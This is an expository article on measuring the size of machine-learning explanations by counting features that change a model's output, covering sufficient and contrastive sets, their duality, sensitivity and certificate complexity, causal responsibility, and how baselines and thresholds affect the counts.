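# Measuring the size of an explanation by the features that change a model's output

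## What explanation size is and why one would count causes

In machine learning, an explanation presents part of a model's reasoning or behaviour in terms a person can understand. Its size is how much the person has to take in. How people measure size depends on the form of the explanation. They might use the depth of a decision tree, the number of sentences in a written justification, or the number of highlighted words in a text.

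When an explanation points at parts of the input, its "size" can mean the number of parts it marks as important or the number that determine the model's output. The two are easy to confuse. We can find the second by changing parts of the input, running the model again and observing the output. A causal count is any measure of explanation size obtained this way.

### Models, features and attributions

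Here, a model is a function that takes an input made up of features and returns an output, such as the class "reject" or a probability of default. A feature is a unit of the input that one keeps or changes as a whole, such as a column in a table of loan applications, a word in a text, or a pixel or square patch of pixels in an image.

The size of an explanation means very little without its unit. An image 224 pixels on a side has 50,176 pixels, or 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an explanation that covers a quarter of the image has size 12,544 in pixels and 49 in patches. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, pools the scores of related features into groups before it computes any size.

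An explanation is local if it concerns one output for one input, and global if it concerns the model as a whole. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 conference papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020, and found that 64% explained single outcomes. Causal counts are also local. A model's output may depend on one column for one applicant and on seven for the next.

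The most common local explanation is the attribution, a list of scores, one per feature, that an explanation method produces for one prediction. Scores can be positive or negative, and a score of zero normally means that the method assigns the feature no role in the prediction. Two methods can produce conflicting lists for the same prediction, so a size computed from the scores describes one method's list and may not describe the model.

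### Why anyone measures size

The size of an explanation is usually measured because people can handle only so much information at once. Nauta and colleagues call this size compactness, and ask that explanations be sparse, short and free of redundancy so that they do not overwhelm the reader. Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, similarly argue that an attribution that uses every feature may be perfectly faithful to the model but too difficult for its user to understand.

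How short an explanation should be depends on who is reading it. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list on which acting on any item changes the output. The scientist can accept a long list with some irrelevant items, because expert knowledge will rule them out, and would be more worried about the list omitting a relevant one. Subhash and colleagues define compactness by the mental effort an explanation demands, but they observe that the measures used in practice are all some form of size. Size is therefore a proxy for effort, and probably a rough one.

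There is another reason for measuring size, and it seems to me the more important one for causal counts.

Without a limit on size, an explanation can trivially succeed by returning the whole input. An explanation that shows the full image contains everything the model used, as Nauta and colleagues point out, but it doesn't show which parts mattered. A single relevant pixel may be correct to point at and still fall far short of accounting for the output. A size is therefore informative only alongside a requirement that the explanation has to meet. For example, a count of forty-nine patches is much more informative if we know that those patches are enough to keep the output as it was. A causal count always comes with a requirement of this kind.

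### What the reviews of evaluation metrics count

Most published measures of an explanation's size do not require that the parts they count change the model's output. Under compactness, Nauta and colleagues cite 39 papers that measure size in features, rules or the length of paths through a tree. They cite only six for counting how many features one must remove, perturb or add before the model's decision changes. They also list a measure for counterfactual explanations, which show an altered input that would have received a different output. This measures how much the input was altered, for example by counting the changed features.

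*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger review, shows the same division more sharply. It sorts proposals for evaluating explanations from 362 publications into 41 groups of metrics, and labels each group by the quality it assesses and by how far it intervenes in the model or the data. Five groups assess compactness, which the review calls parsimony. Four need only the explanation and perhaps the raw input. The fifth measures how much information the explanation shares with the input, and the review places it among metrics that may observe the model. None of the five changes the input to see what happens.

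The review covers the smallest number of features whose removal flips a prediction, but not under size. Dembinsky and colleagues mention it as a variant within a group of 75 references on perturbing features in the order of their scores. They reasonably file that group under fidelity, which is whether an explanation is true to the model. As a result, someone who looks up "size" in the review will find 51 references and may never come across the causal version of the measure.

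According to the DFKI online catalogue that accompanies the review, the usual ways to measure the size of an attribution are to count the nonzero scores, count the scores above a threshold, or compute a statistic of how concentrated the scores are, such as entropy or the Gini index. Each of these is a sparsity measure, a number computed from the attribution scores alone. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Martínez, 2020) introduced the main exception in the literature, effective complexity. This is roughly the number of top-ranked features that must be held fixed to keep the expected change in the output below a tolerance, so computing it requires the model.

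Practice has changed little since then. *DocXEval* includes effective complexity alongside three measures that need only the scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives limited human capacity as the reason to measure complexity, then measures it by the entropy of the scores.

### A loan model where the two ideas part

Suppose a lender's model adds up points and rejects any application that reaches 50. An unpaid default adds 50 points. Nine other columns, such as income and the age of the applicant's bank account, add between 0 and 5 points each. One applicant has an unpaid default and gets the full 5 points on each of the other nine columns, so the model gives the application 95 points and rejects it.

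An attribution that reports the points from each column gives this applicant one score of 50 and nine scores of 5. All ten are nonzero, so counting nonzero scores gives a size of ten. Entropy, which is lowest when one feature has all the points, also overstates the size. Its value here is about the same as for five or six features with equal scores, because the nine small columns together hold nearly half of the points.

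The causal count is one because only the default can change the model's decision. With the default in place, the total stays between 50 and 95 whatever the other nine columns contain, so the model still rejects. Without the default, the total cannot exceed 45, and the model approves.

The attribution is correct, because the nine columns do change the total. If the output of interest were the number of points, all ten features would affect it. But the applicant presumably wants to know about the decision.

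The opposite failure, in which a false explanation gets a good score, is worse. An explanation method could give the postcode a score of 1 and every other feature a score of 0, for every applicant. By any sparsity measure, this is the smallest an explanation can be without being empty. It is also false, because the postcode is not among the columns that add points in this model, so changing it would do nothing. Dembinsky and colleagues warn of a similar case, an explanation that names the same concept for every input and so scores very well on parsimony. A measure that does not use the model cannot detect this kind of error.

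Sparsity measures are still useful for judging how much a person has to read. Someone looking at a chart with ten bars has to read all ten, regardless of how many of them could change the decision, and counting the bars takes no further runs of the model. But the scores don't show how much of the input it takes to determine the output. A causal count isn't a direct measure of understanding either, since one obscure column may puzzle a reader more than five familiar ones.

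### Causes of the output and causes in the world

"Causal" here refers only to what causes the model's output. Changing an input column and rerunning the model shows those causes, but not what causes the events in the world that the model is about.

Nauta and colleagues repeat a well-known example of an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Painting out the snow may change the output, so the snow is a cause of the output, even though it has no effect on whether the animal is a husky or a wolf. An explanation that highlights the snow is correct about this bad classifier, and a causal count should include the snow for the same reason.

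When people's health or money is at stake, it is easier to confuse changing a model's output with changing the outcome it predicts. Subhash and colleagues discuss a loan applicant and a patient who wants to know what to change to reduce a future cardiac risk. In both cases, they say that acting on the listed features should change the model's output. This gives the applicant what they want, because the output is the loan decision, but the patient's output is only a prediction. A change that lowers the predicted risk might leave the heart unchanged if the model relied on something that merely accompanies heart disease.

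Even the applicant should be a little careful. Editing the income column leaves every other column unchanged, whereas earning more in real life may also change savings, debts and time in a job, some of which may be columns too. The edit shows how the function's output changes with income alone, which may differ from how it would change if the applicant earned more.

Nguyen and Martínez make a related distinction between interpretations that are "true to the model" and those that are "true to the data". The two differ in whether the values substituted for a feature depend on the values of the other features. Using values that do makes the inputs more realistic, for instance by avoiding pairing a very high income with an application for a tiny emergency loan. It still doesn't reveal real-world causes, because features can be correlated in the data without one causing the other.

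### A small explanation of a large model

The size of an explanation is also separate from the size of the model. For simple models that imitate a complicated one, the DFKI catalogue lists measures such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules. Subhash and colleagues treat the number of nonzero coefficients in a whole function separately from the complexity of an attribution. These measures describe how much there is to read in the entire model, while a causal count describes one prediction, and one can be large when the other is small.

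A spam filter with billions of weights might mark every message that contains a certain link as spam. For such a message, the link alone is a sufficient explanation of the output, however large the filter is. A function that returns 1 when an odd number of its thirty yes-or-no inputs are "yes" can be described completely in one sentence. But explaining any one of its outputs takes all thirty features, because the values of only twenty-nine don't determine the result.

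### The choices a measurer has to make

Anyone counting causes must first decide what to count. Suppose the lender's model had two default columns worth 50 points each, and an applicant had both defaults. The count is zero if we want the number of columns that could overturn the rejection by themselves, one if we want the number of defaults needed to keep the rejection in place, and two if we want the number that must be cleared to get an approval.

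The measurer must also decide how to remove a feature and when to count the output as changed. A column can't be left out of the input, so its value has to be replaced. Nauta and colleagues report the common criticism that crude replacements, such as zeros, can produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data.

A computer can quickly test all 1,024 subsets of ten columns. The 196 patches of the image above have about 10^59 subsets, too many for any computer to test, so a search has to take shortcuts or exploit the structure of the model.

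A causal count still has to be interpreted, and it has no natural threshold for what makes an explanation good. Dembinsky and colleagues found few metrics of any kind with a clear threshold. A count of seven might be small for an image and large for a loan application, and a different replacement value or a more thorough search might have reduced it to four.

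## Deciding what to count: influential, sufficient and decision-changing features

For the loan applicant with two unpaid defaults, either of which is enough for a rejection, the answer is zero, one or two, depending on which of three causal counts we use. A fourth count, the number of features that play some part in an explanation, gives two.

### Four counts for one prediction

Call the model f, the input v, and its features 1 to n. Each feature has a range of allowed values, such as yes or no for a default. The output f(v) is the class that the model gives this input. The counts are then:

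- **Influential features.** Feature i is influential if changing it alone can alter the output, meaning that f(x) ≠ f(v) for some allowed input x that differs from v only in feature i. The count is the number of such features.
- **The smallest sufficient set.** A set S is sufficient if f(x) = f(v) for every allowed input x that agrees with v on all the features in S. The count is the size of the smallest such set.
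- **The smallest contrastive set.** A set Y is contrastive if f(x) ≠ f(v) for at least one allowed input x that agrees with v on all the features outside Y. The count is again the size of the smallest such set.
- **Relevant features.** A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that has nothing to spare, in the sense that it would stop being sufficient if it lost any of its features. The count is the number of such features.

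The word "every" in the definition of a sufficient set makes this worst-case sufficiency. Masked sufficiency replaces the other features with only one fixed baseline, so it is easier to satisfy, but it breaks some of the rules below.

Researchers who study these sets with formal logic have their own names for them. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a minimal sufficient set an "abductive explanation" and a minimal contrastive set a "contrastive explanation". A set is minimal if removing any feature would stop it from being sufficient or contrastive, respectively. Other papers call an abductive explanation a "sufficient reason" or "prime implicant explanation".

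The counts are easiest to compare on small functions where each feature is 0 or 1. AND returns 1 only if both of its features are 1, OR returns 1 if at least one is, and the majority function returns 1 if at least two of its three features are. When every feature is 1, all three functions return 1, and the counts are as follows.

| Function | Influential features | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest contrastive set | Relevant features |
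|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| OR of two | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Majority of three | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

When all three inputs to the majority function agree, they are like voters in a 3–0 vote. No voter could have changed the result alone, but any two could have by both switching. Fixing one vote therefore doesn't guarantee the result, but fixing any two does. Every pair of voters is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that it would no longer be sufficient without either vote, so all three voters are relevant.

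AND, OR and majority each return 1 when at least t of their n features are 1, for some threshold t. When every feature is 1, it takes t fixed features to guarantee the output of any such function and n − t + 1 changes to overturn it. The two sizes add up to n + 1, so for a given n, outputs that take more features to guarantee take fewer changes to overturn. This rule doesn't hold for models in general.

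For a model with few features, we can find all four counts by checking every subset. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, do this for a decision tree with four yes-or-no features and an input of four zeros, for which the tree returns 0. For each of the 16 subsets, they fix those features at 0 and look up the output for every combination of the others. Fixing features 2 and 3 leaves four combinations, one of which returns 1, so that pair is not sufficient. Only fixing features 2, 3 and 4, or all four, guarantees the output. Changing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone flips the output. The counts, in the order of the table, are 3, 3, 1 and 3.

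Relevance, like the other counts, is defined for a single input. Feature 1 is irrelevant to this prediction, but it can change the tree's output for other inputs. When feature 4 is 1 and features 2 and 3 are 0, switching feature 1 from 0 to 1 changes the output from 1 to 0.

### Subset-minimal sets and smallest sets

A set of features is called subset-minimal if no proper subset of it has the required property. It is a smallest set if no other set with that property has fewer features. Every smallest set is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal set can have many more features than a smallest set.

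Consider a function of twenty binary features that returns 1 if feature 1 is 1, or if features 2 to 20 are all 1. When every feature is 1, feature 1 is sufficient by itself. Features 2 to 20 are also sufficient, and that set of nineteen is subset-minimal because if any one of them were no longer fixed, it and feature 1 could both become 0, and so would the output. Someone who started with all twenty features and removed feature 1 first would therefore be unable to remove any others, and would not learn that a single feature is sufficient.

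Subset-minimality is popular mainly because it is much easier to check. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, since fixing more of the input can't give the output new ways to change. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) uses this to show that it is enough to test the sets formed by removing one feature at a time. If none of them is sufficient, no smaller subset is either. A set of twenty features therefore needs twenty checks rather than about a million.

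There is no similar shortcut for showing that a set is the smallest, because a smaller set may share no features with it, and the problem is computationally hard for many kinds of model. Papers often use "minimal" without specifying which kind of minimality is meant, and a reader who sees a minimal explanation with nineteen features needs to know this before concluding that the output depends on a lot of the input.

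### Why testing one feature at a time fails

The most obvious way to look for causes, changing one feature at a time and rerunning the model, misses causes that are redundant. It finds none for the OR function or the applicant with two defaults, because each feature is put back before the next is changed, and either cause alone is enough to produce the output.

Testing pairs as well would solve this case, but it would fail if there were a third default. The number of tests also rises quickly, since an image of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs and more than 1.2 million triples.

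A count of zero suggests that something is missing, since the output must depend on some feature unless the model is constant. Readers are more easily misled when some features are influential and others are redundant. *Block Sensitivity and Certificate Complexity of Rotation Symmetric Boolean Functions* (2026) gives a construction with this property, and a version with six features is small enough to check by hand.

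A function takes six binary features arranged in a ring and returns 1 if the number of neighbouring pairs with both features at 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. If the features are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 in order around the ring, the last two form the only pair of 1s, so the output is 1. Changing a single feature alters the output if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, so the first, fourth, fifth and sixth features can each alter it alone. The second and third features cannot, because both of their neighbours are 0. But changing the second and third together creates a second pair of 1s, and the output becomes 0.

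All six features are relevant, but someone who tested each one separately would find only four influential and might reasonably dismiss the other two. Those four are not sufficient, because any sufficient set must also contain the second or the third feature. The smallest sufficient set therefore has five features.

### Influential features belong to every sufficient set

One-at-a-time testing is still useful because the number of influential features can't exceed the size of the smallest sufficient set. This holds because every influential feature lies in every sufficient set. If feature i lies outside some sufficient set S, changing i alone leaves every feature in S at its actual value, so the output can't change and i is not influential.

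Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, also prove the converse. If a feature is not influential, all the other features together form a sufficient set. The influential features are therefore exactly those that belong to every sufficient set, known in the literature on formal explanations as necessary features.

Necessary features can be found by changing one feature at a time, which is fast for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network, as long as each feature has few possible values. With thirty yes-or-no features, this takes thirty runs beyond the original one. Numerical features have too many values to try them all, but a decision tree only compares them with certain thresholds. If a tree compares income with three thresholds, only four ranges of income need to be considered.

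One-at-a-time testing therefore gives a lower bound on the size of a sufficient set. If twelve features are influential, every sufficient set has at least twelve features. The bound is exact when the influential features are sufficient by themselves. They are then the only subset-minimal sufficient set, so the number of relevant features is also the same. This happens with AND and with the four-feature decision tree above. When causes are redundant, the bound is too low, and for OR it is zero.

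### Every sufficient set meets every contrastive set

To bound the smallest sufficient set when causes are redundant, we need contrastive sets, which are sets of features that together change the output. A set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one member with every contrastive set. Such a set is called a hitting set for the contrastive sets.

A set of features S is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. To prove this, first suppose S shares no feature with some contrastive set Y. By definition, some change to the features in Y alters the output while all other features, including those in S, stay fixed. So S does not guarantee the output and is not sufficient. Now suppose S is not sufficient. Then some input agrees with v, the input being explained, on S but gets a different output. The features on which the two inputs differ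 form a contrastive set, and none of them is in S.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, established this duality for explanations of machine learning models, building on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. They showed that the subset-minimal sufficient sets are the subset-minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and that the subset-minimal contrastive sets are the subset-minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets.

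We can therefore derive the minimal sets of features that can change the output from the minimal sufficient sets, or the reverse, without running the model again. Capdevielle and Cifuentes describe a decision tree that recommends films by their duration, rating, year and whether they are historical. For a 90-minute, non-historical film from 2005 with a rating of 0.85, there are two subset-minimal sufficient sets: duration with rating, and duration with year. A set that includes at least one feature from each must contain either the duration or both the rating and the year, so changing these features can change the tree's output for this film. The smallest set that can change the output has one feature, and the smallest sufficient set has two. One feature, the duration, is in every minimal sufficient set, and three features are in at least one.

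Because of duality, the definition of a relevant feature could also have used contrastive sets. As *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) records, a feature belongs to some subset-minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some subset-minimal contrastive set. To see one direction, take a feature i in a subset-minimal sufficient set S. Without i, the set is no longer sufficient, so it shares no feature with some contrastive set. Any subset-minimal contrastive set inside that one must still share a feature with S, and that feature can only be i.

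The most useful consequence for measuring explanation size is probably a better lower bound. If five contrastive sets don't overlap, every sufficient set must contain a different feature from each, so it has at least five features. In the ring, the four influential features and the pair of redundant ones give five such sets, and the smallest sufficient set does have five features. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) describes how to compute a smallest sufficient set as a smallest hitting set of all the contrastive sets. This is often faster than looking for the sufficient set directly, even though finding a smallest hitting set is also a hard problem.

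The argument needs worst-case sufficiency. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) prove a similar result for masked images, but only for classifiers whose answer stays the same as more of the image is revealed. They show that real image classifiers can violate this condition.

### Sensitivity and certificate complexity

Theorists studied two of the four counts long before anyone used them for machine learning. *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov, 2010) surveys this work on Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of influential features, meaning bits that each change the output when flipped alone. A certificate is a sufficient set, so called because its bits are enough to verify the output without seeing the rest.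 The certificate complexity at an input is the size of the smallest certificate.

*Sensitivity versus Certificate Complexity of Boolean Functions* (2015) describes certificates geometrically. The eight possible inputs to the three-bit majority function are the corners of a cube, where neighbouring corners differ in one bit. Fixing one bit of the actual input leaves a face of the cube containing that input, and fixing two leaves an edge. A small certificate corresponds to a large region on which the output is constant. Every face that touches the corner 111 has a corner where the majority function returns 0, but the function returns 1 at both ends of every edge that touches 111, so the certificate complexity at 111 is two.

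Block sensitivity lies between sensitivity and certificate complexity. It is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits such that flipping any one whole group flips the output, which is the same as the lower bound from non-overlapping contrastive sets. For majority at 111, the sensitivity is 0 and the certificate complexity is 2. The block sensitivity is 1, because any two pairs of voters overlap, so even the improved bound can be lower than the certificate complexity.

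Sensitivity can be misleadingly low at one input, but theorists usually take the largest value over all inputs. For OR, this removes the gap between sensitivity and certificate complexity. When all n bits are 1, the sensitivity is 0 and the certificate complexity is 1, but when all are 0, both are n. For about thirty years, it was an open problem whether some function could keep a very large gap after taking the maximum. Huang (2019) settled it in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* by proving that a function's maximum block sensitivity is at most the fourth power of its maximum sensitivity. Noam Nisan had already shown that maximum certificate complexity is at most the square of maximum block sensitivity, so maximum certificate complexity is at most the eighth power of maximum sensitivity.

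If a Boolean function has very few influential features at every input, it doesn't need an enormous sufficient set at any input. This is little help in explaining a particular prediction, because the inputs where a model is sensitive may be very different from the one that needs explaining. For example, the model may be sensitive when all features are zero, while the input to explain is all ones.

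### Causes that only matter after other changes

Redundant causes are also an old problem in the philosophy of causation. The simplest test of whether A caused B is whether B would not have happened without A. The test for influence applies this idea to a model's features, and both tests can miss redundant causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. Changing any single vote would not have changed the result, so by this test no voter helped to cause the victory.

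Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's answer is to change some other things first. In their definition, as Chockler and Halpern present it, A is a cause of B if both happened and B depends on A under some contingency, which is a set of changes to other variables that would not remove B by themselves. If five of the eleven voters had chosen the opponent, the candidate would still have won 6–5, and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. Each of the eleven votes is therefore a cause. Likewise, if we clear one of the applicant's two defaults, the rejection stands but depends on the other default.

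This counts both a decisive voter in a 6–5 election and every voter in an 11–0 landslide as causes, which seems to give the landslide voters too much credit. Chockler and Halpern therefore grade causes by a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the least number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause. Anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0. In the majority function at 3–0, one other voter has to switch before a given voter becomes decisive, so k is 1 and each voter has responsibility 1/2. Each feature of OR also has responsibility 1/2, while each feature of AND has responsibility 1 because it is already decisive. In the 11–0 election, k is 5, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

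These numbers are not shares of a whole, since the eleven voters' degrees of responsibility add up to almost two. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that responsibility does not behave like a probability. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the grading agrees qualitatively with how people allocate responsibility.

When the variables are a model's input features, a feature and the k others that have to change first form a contrastive set of k + 1 features. The highest responsibility of any feature is therefore 1 divided by the size of the smallest contrastive set. For the recommended film, the duration has responsibility 1, and the rating and year have 1/2 each.

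Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a later version of the definition that handles redundancy differently. It lets us hold other variables at their actual values but not alter them. Under this version, if two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest and one match would have been enough, neither match is a cause alone, but the two together are. Kelly and Chockler prove that when the features don't affect one another, causes in this sense are the same as subset-minimal contrastive sets. By duality, the relevant features are then exactly those that form part of some cause. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, apply the same theory to images by treating each pixel as either shown or masked.

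Causal models can also make distinctions that can't be drawn from a model's inputs and outputs alone. In another example from *Responsibility and Blame*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's gets there first. A causal model that includes which rock hits the bottle gives Suzy responsibility 1/2 and Billy 0, but one that includes only the throws and the shattering gives them equal responsibility. Similarly, a lender's program might stop as soon as it finds one default and never read the second column. All four causal counts would still count the two defaults equally, because they depend only on the output for each input.

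### Which question each count answers

The number of influential features is the number of columns in which an error in that column alone could have changed the lender's decision. For the applicant with two defaults, it is zero, so no single error in the data could have caused the rejection. That is useful to know, but zero would be a clearly wrong answer to "how many things mattered?"

Ignatiev and colleagues associate sufficient sets with the question "Why?" and contrastive sets with "Why not?". The smallest sufficient set is the shortest reason that guarantees the decision, which here is one default. An applicant who heard only that reason might clear the default, apply again and be rejected again. They need the smallest contrastive set, which contains both defaults. The size of that set counts only the columns to change, not how hard each change would be. If the model has more than two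 classes, the new output may also not be the one the applicant wanted.

An auditor who wants to know whether age could have played a part should look at the relevant features. Huang, Cooper and colleagues cite the search for sensitive features in explanations as a reason to study relevance. Checking one sufficient set is not enough, because age may be missing from that set but present in another. The auditor also cannot infer relevance from attribution scores. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that even exact Shapley values, a popular kind of score, can be nonzero for irrelevant features.

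The number of relevant features can, however, be a poor guide to how much a person has to read. In the function of twenty features above, all twenty are relevant, although feature 1 alone guarantees the output. The relevant features can also form a great many sufficient sets. A unanimous vote of 21 people has 352,716 subset-minimal sufficient sets, one for each group of eleven, and they are all the same kind of reason.

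## Deciding how to remove a feature and when the output has changed

A causal count depends on three decisions we make before searching: what counts as one feature, what replaces a removed feature, and how much the output must differ to count as changed.

### The unit

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object that an earlier method, SAG, only combines patches of a fixed size. Its sets are minimal as combinations of patches, but probably contain many unnecessary pixels. For example, suppose the smallest set of 16 by 16 pixel patches that guarantees an image's class has three patches, or 768 pixels. A search over single pixels might need only forty, because it can drop the parts of each patch that have no effect.

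No formula converts the number of patches in the smallest sufficient set into the number of pixels. If the smallest set has three patches, then under worst-case sufficiency we know only that the smallest sufficient set of pixels has between 3 and 768 members. If two pixels were sufficient, the one or two patches containing them would be sufficient too. With masked sufficiency, even the lower limit can fail, because revealing the rest of a patch may change the class.

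Giving the size as a share of the input doesn't help much either. Three of 196 patches are 1.5% of the image, and forty of 50,176 pixels are 0.08%. Shares are useful for comparing models that use the same unit but take images of different sizes, which is how Kelly and colleagues use them.

Text has the same problem, because language models split it into tokens, which may be words or parts of words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. Masking the top five pairs can hide ten tokens, so pairs would look more powerful than single tokens just because they hide more of the text. The paper therefore allows the same number of tokens to be masked in a given text for each type of explanation.

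In *DocXEval*, a word can count as up to three features: its text, its place in the reading order and its location on the page. Ten features could therefore come from ten different words or from as few as four. For a model that ignores page layout, each word counts as only two features, so the total number of features in the same document differs between models.

Some parts of the input may also be exempt from removal. When explaining a model's answer to a question about a passage, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) never removes words from the question. Its explanation sizes therefore leave out the question, even though the answer depends on it.

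### What to put in a feature's place

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three ways to represent an absent feature: a fixed baseline, random draws that ignore the values of the other features, and random draws conditional on the features we keep. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, also consider worst-case sufficiency, which covers either every value the feature is allowed to take or only those within a small radius of its actual value.

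A small model shows how much this matters. It adds three features, each between 0 and 1, and returns "yes" if the total is at least 2. In the data, all three features are 1 in 90% of cases and all are 0 in the rest. For an input of three 1s, the number of features we must hold fixed to keep the "yes" is as follows.

| Replacement for the other features | Features to hold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| The average, 0.9 | 0 |
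| Draws that ignore the held features, with "yes" at least 95% of the time | 0 |
| Draws conditional on the held features, with "yes" at least 95% of the time | 1 |
| Every value from 0 to 1 | 2 |
| Every value within 0.1 of the actual one | 0 |

If we hold no features fixed and draw each one separately, at least two of them are 1 with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%, which passes the 95% test. If we draw them together, as they occur in the data, we get three 0s 10% of the time and fail the test, but holding any one feature at 1 makes the others 1 too.

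The thresholds affect the count as much as the scheme does. If we required "yes" 98% of the time, we would need to hold one feature fixed under separate draws. For the last row, the count is zero up to a radius of one third, one up to a radius of one half, and two beyond that.

In this example, a set that passes the worst-case test passes all the others, because the other tests only use values between 0 and 1. This may not hold when the baseline is not an allowed value. For example, many language models have a mask token that stands for a hidden word and never occurs in real text. A set of words could guarantee the output whatever real words surround it, but the output could still change when mask tokens surround it.

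Checking a set of features against one baseline takes a single run of the model. Random draws take many runs and give only an estimate. Checking every value generally requires a proof about the model. Bassan and colleagues recommend this worst-case test for safety-critical systems, where a single exception can matter. They also point out that the result of a single-baseline check depends heavily on the baseline chosen.

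### Unread columns and values that are already zero

Conditional draws can make a feature the model never uses look like a complete explanation. Suppose a lender's model rejects everyone with an unpaid default and uses no other feature. The data also has a column for whether a debt collector is involved, which is "yes" exactly when there is a default.

If we hold only a rejected applicant's debt-collector column at "yes" and draw the other columns conditional on it, every draw includes a default and the model always rejects. The debt-collector column is therefore a sufficient set of size one, even though the model doesn't read it. If we instead redraw only the default column, with the debt-collector column still at "yes", it always comes back as a default, so the only column the model reads seems to have no influence.

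Draws that ignore the other columns avoid both errors, but they produce applicants who can't exist, such as one with a debt collector and no default. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of draw are sure to agree only when the features are independent. To find out what the model uses, we should ignore the correlations and accept some strange inputs. Conditional draws are better for finding out what we can infer about the likely output from a column.

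A zero baseline has a different problem. Replacing a 0 with 0 leaves the input unchanged, so a feature that is already 0 can never belong to a subset-minimal sufficient set under that baseline. For example, a lender might approve an applicant with no defaults because both default columns are 0. Under a zero baseline the sufficient set is empty, which suggests that the approval did not depend on any feature. In the worst case, where removed features can take any value, the approval requires both columns to stay at 0.

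This happens with images too. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, mask patches of brain scans with black, and mention that some patches are already black. If a model calls a scan healthy partly because a region is black, masking that region changes nothing, so the test can't show that the region mattered. Zero doesn't always mean black, because some researchers, such as Kelly and colleagues, insert zeros after preprocessing the image, which may have shifted the scale. A second baseline that differs from the first at every feature would catch features that already equal the first, because no feature can equal both.

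### When the output counts as changed

For a classifier, the obvious test is whether the top class stays the same. Kelly and colleagues use this test. They criticise SAG for instead checking whether the model's confidence stays above a set fraction of its confidence on the full image, a test that almost any set of patches passes if the fraction is low enough.

The threshold test and the top-class test can disagree in both directions. Suppose a model gives "seashell" a probability of 0.60 for the full image, and the threshold is half of that, 0.30. One masked image gets 0.32 for "seashell" and 0.40 for "snail", so it passes the threshold although the top class has changed. Another gets 0.05 for "seashell" and less for each of several hundred other classes, so it keeps the top class but fails the threshold. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the model's confidence on their own sets is sometimes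 very low.

Other tests measure how far the output has moved. For effective complexity, *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* uses the expected loss and leaves the tolerance to the user. *DocXEval* divides the change in the predicted class's probability by the original probability, squares the result and compares it with 0.1, so a relative change of more than about 32% counts as a change in the output. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 passes this threshold, but so does a rise from 0.60 to 0.80, even though the rise only increases the probability of the same class.

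Hase and colleagues instead fix the size first, keeping 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, and then measure how much confidence the model loses. Their average over the four sizes is useful for comparing explanation methods, but it isn't a count of tokens. To get a count, we would have to choose an acceptable loss and find the fewest tokens we could keep without exceeding it.

Generated text has no top class, and its wording can differ between runs of the same prompt. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2, an early language model, and scored the sentiment of each story. Removing "horrible" shifted the scores upwards and raised their average above zero. Individual stories still varied, so we can't say that the word turns a positive story into a negative one.

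Sentiment is only one part of meaning, so a test of sentiment would treat two equally cheerful stories as the same output even if their plots were entirely different. Whatever the test measures, the shift should at least exceed the difference between two batches of runs of the unchanged prompt.

### Masked inputs are unlike the training data

Training data rarely includes half-blackened photographs or sentences full of masks. When masking changes a model's output, the cause may be that the new input is unfamiliar, rather than that the features are missing. Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan that a model correctly labels "tumor". After they black out irrelevant patches, the model labels it "healthy", even though the tumor is still visible.

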